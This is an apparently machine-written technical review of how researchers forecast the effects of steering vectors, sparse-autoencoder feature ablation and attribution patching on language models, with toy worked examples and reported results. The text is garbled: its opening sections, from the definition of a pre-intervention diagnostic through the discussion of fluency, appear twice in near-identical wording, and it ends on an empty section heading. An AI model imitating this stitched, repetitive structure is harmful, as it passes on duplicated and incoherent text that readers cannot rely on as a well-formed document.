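# Predicting how a language model will respond to an intervention before making it

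## What is being predicted, and from what?

A pre-intervention diagnostic is a measurement researchers take of a language model before changing it, to forecast what the change will do. The change might be fine-tuning (further training, which changes the model's weights), an edit to a few chosen weights, or steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers the model computes as it runs. Most work on such forecasts concerns steering. Nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open models of at most about 14 billion parameters.

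The main reason to predict a model's response is to save computation. Steering works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and researchers usually find out which by trying it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) ran every candidate direction at eight non-zero strengths on 100 prompts. This required 800 generated answers per direction, and one model had 300 directions. A quick measurement that separated the promising directions from the hopeless ones would save most of that work.

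### The residual stream and the directions in it

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, fairly small by current standards, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

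Since each layer adds to the vector, a researcher can add to it too. Researchers hope that a behaviour or concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the vector along that direction produces more of it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak version of this idea (some features are approximately directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are), and judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as the behaviour being steered is one of those features.

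To find a direction, one collects activations (values of the residual stream at a chosen layer) on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't. The simplest recipe subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

This is a difference-of-means steering vector. The alternative is to train a probe, a linear classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart, and steer with its weights, which also form a vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways to control models, uses both methods to detect a concept in text and to make the model produce it, two tasks that are easy to confuse.

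Steering itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. Suppose the residual stream had just two entries and stood at h = (3, 1), and suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. With α = 5 the new value is (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5). The component of the stream along v, which is the dot product h·v, goes from 2.6 to 7.6. It rises by exactly α, as intended. But take another direction, w = (1, 0), which stands for something unrelated. Its cosine similarity to v (the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) is 0.6, and the component along w goes from 3 to 6. Nobody wanted that. Only a direction at right angles to v, such as (−0.8, 0.6), keeps its old value.

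Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, x − (x·r)r, where r is a direction of length 1. In the toy case, r = v, and the result is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v.

This arithmetic is exact, but it extends only to the layer where the intervention is made. Every later layer computes something nonlinear from the altered vector, and the model's output depends on those computations, which is why a forecast is needed.

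### Features from sparse autoencoders

Difference-of-means vectors require someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a large dictionary of directions without labels. It is a small separate network with two halves, here in the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a very long list a, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry is a feature, and the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation is its decoder direction. Khan and colleagues used dictionaries with between 16,384 and 131,072 features.

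In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature switches on, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream once it is on. The two vectors may not have the same meaning to a human reader.

The meaning of "coefficient" depends on the method used to steer with a feature. Khan and colleagues add α times the decoder direction, regardless of the feature's prior activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamp the feature's activation to a chosen value, decode, and add back the part of the model's original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. From their equations, clamping a feature from its current activation z to α adds (α − z) times the decoder direction, so the size of the push depends on the context. For the same α, the two methods have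 the same effect only where the feature was off. Liu and Deng ablate a feature by setting its activation to zero, which subtracts z times the decoder direction. Unlike projecting the direction out, this leaves in place any contribution other features make to that direction.

### Outcomes that a forecast may concern

"Will it work?" covers several questions, and a measurement can answer one of them and be useless for another.

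The most basic is whether the target behaviour changes at all. Close to it is how large a coefficient the change takes. Khan and colleagues define the second precisely. Let B(α) be the share of prompts that the model refuses under coefficient α. Then

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ T}

with T set at 10 percentage points. If a feature hasn't reached the threshold by α = 20, the top of their grid, its α* is known only to exceed 20. (Statisticians call such a value censored.) Pharmacologists make a similar distinction between a drug's potency, the dose that a given effect takes, and its efficacy, the largest effect that any dose achieves. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) carries the two terms over to steering. They do come apart: on one model, Qwen3-8B, Khan and colleagues could forecast whether a feature would steer but not which of the responsive features would need the bigger push.

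Other studies measure steerability differently. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the slope at which the model's preference for the target answer over its opposite, in logits, rises with the coefficient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the change in the probability of a target token. A high slope means that a behaviour is easy to steer, whereas a high α* means that a feature is hard to steer, so a negative correlation with α* can mean the same thing as a positive correlation with the slope.

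Raw coefficients also transfer poorly from one setup to another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that on two of their three models, probe vectors needed coefficients roughly 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors for a comparable effect. A forecast of "α of about 5" means little unless it also gives the method, the model and the length of the vector.

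A forecast can also cover how consistent an effect is across contexts. The average effect can be substantial even when many prompts show little change, and Braun's review of earlier work describes inputs on which steering pushes the model in the wrong direction. A forecast of the average doesn't capture this variation. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* also distinguishes two levels of prediction. Fan and colleagues try to predict which single attempts succeed, given a particular prompt, concept and strength. Billa's subject is predicting the layer and the family of concepts for which a vector works, and success at one level doesn't carry over to the other.

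Collateral effects are changes outside the target, such as the unwanted rise along w in the toy example. Braun cites a real case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Billa measures collateral effects on 50 unrelated prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering (zero if they are identical, larger the more they differ). Khan and colleagues' diagnostic forecasts how strong the intervention must be but doesn't estimate collateral effects, which they leave for future work.

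Loss of fluency is also a collateral effect, but it is common enough to deserve its own measure. When the steering coefficient is too large, models fall into repetition or nonsense. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. They then take the harmonic mean, so a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. Fan and colleagues sort attempts into under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, and over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Bhattarai and Alhanai test only multiple-choice questions, not free-form text, and they note that the behaviours that are easiest to steer by their measure might also lose the most fluency. I would take that caveat seriously for any diagnostic validated only on logits.

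## What is being predicted, and from what?

A pre-intervention diagnostic is a measurement researchers make on a language model before altering it, to forecast what the alteration will do. The alteration might be fine-tuning (further training, which changes the model's weights), editing a few chosen weights, or steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers the model computes as it runs. Most work on such forecasts concerns steering. Nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open models of at most about 14 billion parameters.

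The main reason to predict an intervention's effect is to avoid unnecessary testing. Steering works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others, and the usual way to find out which is to try it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested each direction at eight non-zero strengths on 100 prompts, which required 800 generated answers per direction. For one model, they had 300 directions. A quick measurement that separated promising directions from unpromising ones would save most of that work.

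### The residual stream and the directions in it

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

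Since each layer works by adding to the vector, a researcher can add to it too. Researchers hope that a behaviour or concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the vector along that direction produces more of the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak version of this idea (some features are approximately directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are), and judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. Steering needs only the weak version, provided it holds for the behaviour being steered.

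To find a direction, one collects activations (values of the residual stream at a chosen layer) on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't. The simplest recipe subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

This is a difference-of-means steering vector. The alternative is a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights also form a vector that can be used for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways to control models, uses both methods to detect a concept in text and to make the model produce it, two tasks that are easy to confuse.

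Steering itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. Suppose the residual stream had just two entries and stood at h = (3, 1), and suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. With α = 5 the new value is (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5). The component of the stream along v, which is the dot product h·v, goes from 2.6 to 7.6. It rises by exactly α, as intended. But take another direction, w = (1, 0), which stands for something else. Its cosine similarity to v (the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) is 0.6, and the component along w goes from 3 to 6. Nobody wanted that. Only a direction at right angles to v, such as (−0.8, 0.6), keeps its old value.

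Ablation instead removes a direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula x − (x·r)r, where r is a direction of length 1. In the toy case, this yields (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v.

This arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the layer where the intervention is made. Every later layer computes something nonlinear from the altered vector, and the model's output depends on those computations, so the effect on the output has to be forecast.

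### Features from sparse autoencoders

Difference-of-means vectors require someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a large dictionary of directions without labels. It is a small separate network with two halves, here in the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a very long list a, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry is a feature, and the vector it contributes to the rebuilt activation is its decoder direction. Khan and colleagues used dictionaries of between 16,384 and 131,072 features.

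*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature switches on, and the decoder vector enters the residual stream once it is on. The two vectors don't necessarily have the same meaning to a human reader.

There are different ways to steer with a feature, and "coefficient" means different things in them. Khan and colleagues add α times the decoder direction, regardless of the feature's prior activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp the feature's activation to a chosen value, decode, and add back the part of the model's original activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It follows from their equations that clamping a feature from its current activation z to α adds (α − z) times the decoder direction, so the size of the change depends on the context. The two methods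 agree only where the feature's activation was zero. Liu and Deng ablate a feature by setting its activation to zero, which subtracts z times the decoder direction. Other features may also contribute to that direction, and ablation leaves their contributions in place, whereas projecting the direction out would remove them.

### Outcomes that a forecast may concern

"Will it work?" covers several questions, and a measurement can answer one of them and be useless for another.

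The most basic is whether the target behaviour changes at all. Close to it is how large a coefficient the change takes. Khan and colleagues define the second precisely. Let B(α) be the share of prompts that the model refuses under coefficient α. Then

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ T}

with T set at 10 percentage points. If a feature hasn't reached the threshold by α = 20, the top of their grid, all one knows is that its α* exceeds 20. (Statisticians call such a value censored.) Pharmacologists make a similar distinction between a drug's potency, the dose that a given effect takes, and its efficacy, the largest effect that any dose achieves. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) carries the two terms over to steering. Forecasts can split along this line: on one model, Qwen3-8B, Khan and colleagues could predict whether a feature would steer but not which of the responsive features would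 need the bigger push.

Other studies measure steerability differently. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the slope at which the model's preference for the target answer over its opposite, in logits, rises with the coefficient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the change in the probability of a target token. Behaviours that are easy to steer have a high slope but a low α*, so a negative correlation with α* can indicate the same relationship as a positive correlation with the slope.

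Raw coefficients also transfer poorly between setups. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that on two of their three models, probe vectors needed coefficients roughly 20 times as large as those for difference-of-means vectors to get a comparable effect. A forecast of "α of about 5" means little unless it also states the method, the model and the length of the vector.

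A forecast can also address how consistent an effect is across contexts. An intervention can have a large average effect while barely changing the model's response to many individual prompts, and Braun describes earlier work in which steering pushed the model the wrong way on some inputs. A forecast of the average would not reveal this. The scope of the forecast also matters. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* distinguishes predicting which single attempts succeed (a particular prompt, concept and strength), as Fan and colleagues do, from predicting the layer and the family of concepts for which a vector works, as Billa does. A diagnostic that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at the other.

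Collateral effects are changes outside the target, like the unwanted rise along w in the toy example. Braun cites a real case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Billa measures the collateral effect on 50 unrelated prompts as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering (zero if they are identical, and larger the more they differ). Khan and colleagues leave off-target effects for future work, so their diagnostic concerns how strongly one must steer and doesn't estimate what else will change.

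Loss of fluency is also a collateral effect, but it is common enough to have its own measures. When the coefficient is too large, models repeat themselves or produce nonsense. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. They then take the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Fan and colleagues sort attempts into under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, and over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Bhattarai and Alhanai use multiple-choice questions and don't test the fluency of free-form text. They note that steering might reduce fluency more for behaviours that are easier to steer by their measure. The same concern applies to any diagnostic validated only on logits.

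### What each kind of diagnostic requires

The candidates differ a good deal in what a researcher must have in hand. From least to most:

- Weights only. With an SAE's decoder matrix one can compute how crowded a feature's decoder direction is, meaning how similar it is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The model never has to run.
- Activations on ordinary text. Arad and colleagues collect the tokens on which a feature activates most strongly, and count how many of them also appear among the tokens that its decoder direction favours when they apply the model's output matrix to it. (Applying the output matrix before the final layer is a trick called the logit lens.)
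- Labelled contrast examples. These allow measures of separability: how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie, relative to the spread within each group. Billa needs labels of another kind, prompts with a known next token ("Paris is the capital of", then "France"), and checks at which layers the logit lens already gives the right answer.
- Gradients. One backward pass through the model gives the rate at which a chosen logit would change as α leaves zero, which is a good guide only while α stays small. Billa estimates a related quantity without a backward pass, by nudging the activation in ten random directions, each time by 1% of its length, and recording how much the logits move.
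- A brief trial of the intervention. Arad and colleagues amplify a feature during a single forward pass on the prompt "In my experience," and see whether its favoured tokens become more probable. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write its first few tokens, compare its internal states with those of the unsteered model on the same tokens, and pass the differences to a classifier.

Weights, ordinary activations, contrast examples and gradients all come from the unmodified model, so they can be measured strictly before the intervention. Billa's random nudges are a borderline case, since they disturb the model but not in the direction that anyone plans to steer. A brief trial already applies the intervention, but it comes before the part that takes the most work, generating and grading the full answers, and for many purposes that is good enough. Fan and colleagues also had to train their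 classifier on a large set of steered answers that someone had already generated and labelled.

These categories overlap in practice. Khan and colleagues compute decoder crowding from weights alone, but they first discarded features that failed a brief-trial test. Their results therefore cover only features that had already shown some effect on the output, and don't show whether the measure works on an unfiltered dictionary. The list also doesn't follow computing time exactly. A weights-only prediction requires a trained SAE, and training one takes much more computing time than a single altered forward pass.

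### The statistics

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Spearman correlation (ρ) first replaces the values with their ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings agree. The difference matters when a few extreme cases largely determine the straight-line fit. For one separability measure on Gemma 3 12B, Bhattarai and Alhanai report a Pearson correlation of 0.82 and a Spearman correlation of 0.65.

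A diagnostic can also rank features well but predict their numerical values poorly. Khan and colleagues found clear rank correlations between crowding and α*, but their regression explained almost none of the variation in α* on held-out features. They attributed this to their coarse grid of coefficients. Such a diagnostic can help someone choose which feature to try first, but not what coefficient to use.

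The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the diagnostic gives a randomly chosen feature that steers a higher score than a randomly chosen feature that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on the cutoff between yes and no. Khan and colleagues set it at α* ≤ 3, which classes a feature that steers perfectly well at α = 5 as hard to steer.

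Cross-validation tests whether a predictor works beyond the cases it was fitted to, by fitting it on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating with different splits. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same method to choose a coefficient for each feature, picking the best value on some answers and reporting the score on others. The difficulty of the test depends on which data are held out. Fan and colleagues hold out whole concepts as well as new prompts for familiar concepts, and the whole-concept test is closer to forecasting a behaviour that nobody has steered yet.

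## Why might a measurement on the unaltered model forecast an intervention's effect?

Let F be the number a researcher wants to change, such as the logit of a target token or the log-probability of an answer. With the prompt fixed, F depends on the residual stream h at the layer where the researcher intervenes. The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F changes with each entry of h, and calculus gives the effect of a small step α along a direction d:

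F(h + αd) ≈ F(h) + α (d·∇F(h))

The quantity in brackets is the slope of F along d. If the gradient were (2, −1), the slope along the toy direction v = (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.4, and a step of 0.1 in that direction would raise F by about 0.04.

A pre-intervention diagnostic could work basically because both F(h) and the slope can be measured on the unaltered model. Any property that tracks the slope should also track the effect of a small step, even if it doesn't equal the slope. If features with higher scores tend to have steeper slopes, ranking them by score puts them in roughly the right order of effect. The same approximation can be used to forecast the required strength. Raising F by t takes α ≈ t / (d·∇F(h)), so a feature with twice the slope needs about half the coefficient.

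The structure of the residual stream suggests one property that might track the slope. The final vector is h plus whatever the later layers add. Ignoring the normalisation just before the output matrix, a token's logit is u·h_final, where u is that token's row of the matrix. Then

d·∇F(h) = u·d + (the contribution of later layers)

The first term can be computed from the weights alone by applying the output matrix to a decoder direction, as Arad and colleagues do. It approximates the slope well if the later layers contribute little, or contribute roughly in proportion to the first term. No similar derivation links decoder crowding to the slope, so experiments have to test whether the two are related.

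A researcher can also compute the gradient directly. One backward pass gives ∇F for a prompt, and its dot product with each decoder direction in a dictionary then forecasts the effect of steering along that direction, with little extra compute. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared these forecasts with actual steering for 380 feature-task pairs, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The predicted slope had the right sign for all 380 pairs, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 on each model. However, the steering steps were tiny, typically changing the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%.

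### Association is not effect

Researchers often look for features by a different route, asking which activations rise and fall with a behaviour across ordinary prompts. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let the residual stream have two entries, with

F = 2·h₁ and h₂ = h₁ + noise

where h₁ has variance 1 and the noise, which is independent of h₁, has variance 0.25. The covariance of h₂ and F is 2, and their standard deviations are √1.25 ≈ 1.12 and 2, so their correlation is 2 / (1.12 × 2) ≈ 0.89. A straight-line fit of F on h₂ has slope 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, which suggests that adding 1 to h₂ would raise F by 1.6. In fact it would do nothing. F depends only on h₁, and h₂ predicts F only because it is a noisy copy of h₁.

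A regression on both entries would find the correct coefficients, 2 and 0, but only because of the noise. If h₂ always equalled h₁, no amount of ordinary data could distinguish F = 2·h₁ from F = 2·h₂ or F = h₁ + h₂, even though adding 1 to h₂ would change F by 0, 2 or 1 respectively. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the observed activations never vary along some direction, the observations are compatible with any slope along it. Correlations, differences between class means and probe weights all have this limitation. The gradient doesn't, because it is calculated from the model's own computation rather than estimated from a sample of activations and outputs.

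It's unclear how much this theorem matters in practice. Guo and colleagues sorted their evaluation prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so its activations could vary in at most 10 dimensions, and the typical steering direction lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. With more prompts, the activations might vary in many more dimensions. The proof also allows F to be nearly any smooth function, whereas a trained model is one particular function. So the theorem shows that association isn't guaranteed to forecast effect, but association could still be a decent guide, and only experiments can show whether it is.

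The experiments suggest that a probe fitted to the unaltered model often forecasts the effect of steering poorly. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers, and F was the log-probability of the correct answer. The effect of steering on F was forecast in two ways, from the gradient and from a probe, here a straight-line fit of F on the component of the final token's activation along the feature's decoder direction. Among the features with the largest probe slopes, the probe overstated the effect of a small steering step by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model.

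Choosing features for their extreme probe slopes can exaggerate the gap between the probe and gradient slopes. Guo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with features selected by FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlations between features. The gap was smaller but still large, with the median gradient slope at 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe slope. They also ran simulations in which sampling noise was the only source of disagreement, and none of the 20,000 simulations for any model produced a gap as large as the real one.

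Some of the disagreement between a probe and a small intervention arises because F is curved, rather than because features are correlated. Suppose an activation x is either −1 or 1, and F = x³. The line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the gradient is 3 at both. A probe fits the difference between prompts, while the effect of a small intervention depends on the slope at each prompt. In the experiments, the error from curvature was about as large as the error from correlated activations.

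Guo and colleagues then ablated single features. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance because it used only the final token, and many features were inactive there but active earlier in the prompt. For those features the probe predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoid this problem, but they still overstated the effect by a factor of about 3 to 18 and predicted a different sign from the gradient for 16% to 54% of features.

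FDFI can rank a feature with little effect on the output above one with a larger effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation by only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards, under a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

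A broader test is better evidence on that point. For each task, they selected up to ten features using one set of prompts and ablated them together on other prompts. Features chosen by gradient had a larger effect than features chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had a larger effect than features chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference from FDFI included zero. Some association-based methods are evidently much better than others. The test favours the gradient, though, because it measures the change in the same log-probability that the gradient was used to maximise, and a bigger change isn't always more useful.

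### Steps that are too large for the slope

Changing a model's behaviour by steering usually takes more than a tiny step. Suppose F depends on the coefficient as F = tanh(α), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. Its slope at α = 0 is 1, so the first-order forecast for a step of 3 is an increase of 3. The real increase is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995, about a third of the forecast.

The forecast can also rank features wrongly. The curve 5·tanh(α/5) also has slope 1 at zero but levels off at 5, and a step of 3 raises it by about 2.7. The two features would get the same forecast, but if the behaviour required F to rise by 2, no coefficient would be enough for the first. In the pharmacologists' terms, the slope at zero tells us something about potency but nothing about efficacy.

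Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this kind of error for a related intervention, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt. (Attribution patching is the name for estimating the result from the gradient.) If δ is the change in the activation, then

F(h + δ) − F(h) = δ·∇F + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how F curves. Doubling the step doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The remainder can grow roughly eightfold.

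The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average first-order error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Factual recall was the hardest task, with an error of 42% or more on every model. The slope can underpredict an effect as well as overpredict it. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

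Including the second-order term takes one more backward pass and sometimes nearly removes the error. The error fell from 7.4% to 0.6% on a task in which Gemma-2-2B had to produce a number greater than a given number in the prompt, but only from 69% to 66% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. The tanh example shows why a correction can fail. Because tanh has no curvature at zero, the second-order term changes nothing, and adding the third-order term changes the forecast from 3 to −6.

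Splitting the step works much better. Five steps of 0.6 along the tanh curve, with the slope and curvature recomputed before each, give a total of 1.02. Zhang and Wang did the same with their models. On one Pythia-410M task, a single second-order correction had raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. But every step after the first uses the slope of a partly altered model, so the method is a kind of brief trial rather than a measurement on the unaltered model.

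Most of the error came from the layers after the intervention. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A diagnostic that measures only a feature or its layer therefore can't detect where the first-order forecast fails. The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term, measured on the unaltered model, does a bit better. On Pythia-410M it separated estimates that were off by more than 50% from the rest with an AUROC of 0.70. At the suggested cutoff it caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad.

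For steering with SAE features, Guo and colleagues looked for the point where the slope stops being useful. They pushed each FDFI-selected feature by an amount equal to its highest observed activation, and then by five times that amount:

| | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|
| Features for which the slope was off by more than half | 4% to 24% | 65% to 74% |
| Cases in which the model's top choice of first answer token changed | 5% to 22% | 30% to 68% |
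| Model–task combinations (of 28) in which the steepest slope picked out the most responsive feature | 16 | 5 |

The ranges cover the four models. Choosing at random would identify the most responsive feature in about 3 of the 28 combinations, while using the slope identified it in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation. The slope is therefore most reliable for steps that barely alter the output. Once steering often changes the model's answer, the slope poorly predicts how large the effect will be and which feature will have the largest one.

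### Effects that vary with context

The gradient depends on h, and so on the prompt. For example, if F = h₁·h₂, the slope along h₁ is h₂. Adding 1 to h₁ raises F by 1 on prompts where h₂ = 1 and lowers it by 1 where h₂ = −1. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average effect is zero, and a forecast of zero would be wrong for every prompt. A forecast that assigns one number to each feature assumes that effects don't often vary this much between prompts.

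Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested that assumption on Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model twice, once with a feature present and once with it removed. The difference between the two sets of logits is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They repeated this on up to 64 prompts per feature and scaled each vector to length 1 so that only the pattern of changes mattered. They then checked whether the vectors for a feature pointed the same way. If not, they looked for another simple structure, such as two opposite directions or a small number of shared dimensions.

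They studied two groups of features. "Value-like" features are associated with stored facts, and here they came from a procedure that finds features involved in which country the model names for a city. "Pointer-like" features are associated with an operation on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a rule, and were active on at least 90% of the examples of such a task. Adding up the counts for the three SAEs gives:

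| Pattern of logit changes across prompts | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| Two opposite directions on one axis | 14 | 0 |
| Several distinct directions | 12 | 0 |
| Low-dimensional, usually with several dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern fitted | 5,960 | 159 |
| Too few usable prompts | 8,750 | 0 |

Only 25 (about 0.2%) of the 10,632 value-like features with enough prompts had a single shared direction. The share is also tiny in the pointer-like column, although that column counts a feature once for each task in which it turned up. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy whichever word came earlier must favour "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Such features can still matter a great deal to the model, since removing nine of them together from one SAE reduced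 accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18%.

These counts overstate the problem for forecasting. More than half of the features with enough prompts received no label, which doesn't show that their effects are inconsistent. The test also covers the entire vocabulary, whereas a forecast usually concerns one outcome. A feature could raise the target logit by the same amount on every prompt, and Hoang and colleagues would still class it as diffuse if its effects on other tokens varied enough. Removing a feature is also a full-sized step, so differences between prompts reflect both changes in the slope and the curvature discussed above. The results are strong evidence against predicting all of a feature's effects from a single direction in logit space, but they don't establish whether its effect on a chosen target is stable.

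Ablation adds another source of variation, because the size of the activation being removed also depends on the prompt. Computing the forecast for each prompt and then averaging accounts for any tendency of the feature's activation and slope to vary together. Multiplying the average activation by the average slope omits this contribution. In Guo and colleagues' data, the omitted contribution was larger than the product of the averages for 17% of the selected features on Llama 3.1 8B and for 52% on GPT-2.

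### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also counteract an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and to the full range of text used in pretraining. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

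How this compensation affects a forecast depends on whether it is part of the model's normal operation. Suppose the direct term u·d is 1, and a later layer always cancels 70% of whatever arrives along d. A step of 1 then raises the logit by 0.3. Applying the output matrix to d gives a forecast of 1, more than three times the actual effect, because that calculation skips the later layers. The gradient accounts for them and gives 0.3. If the later layer instead reacts only to changes above some threshold, the gradient at zero is also 1, and measuring the slope there cannot reveal the compensation that a larger step would trigger.

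Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the first picture is closer to the truth. They treat an ablation as one setting of a dial λ, the signed strength of the contrast that a component carries, and propose that a later unit r responds along a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here γ_r is a gain that the unit already has before any ablation. On a task about judging facts, 68 of the 81 later directions examined in four models followed this law, and the other 13 did not. If the law holds more widely, researchers could measure apparent self-repair in advance, and a gradient taken through the whole network would already include it. However, a single type of task is a narrow basis for a general claim about compensation.

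## Can a sparse autoencoder's weights predict how its features will steer?

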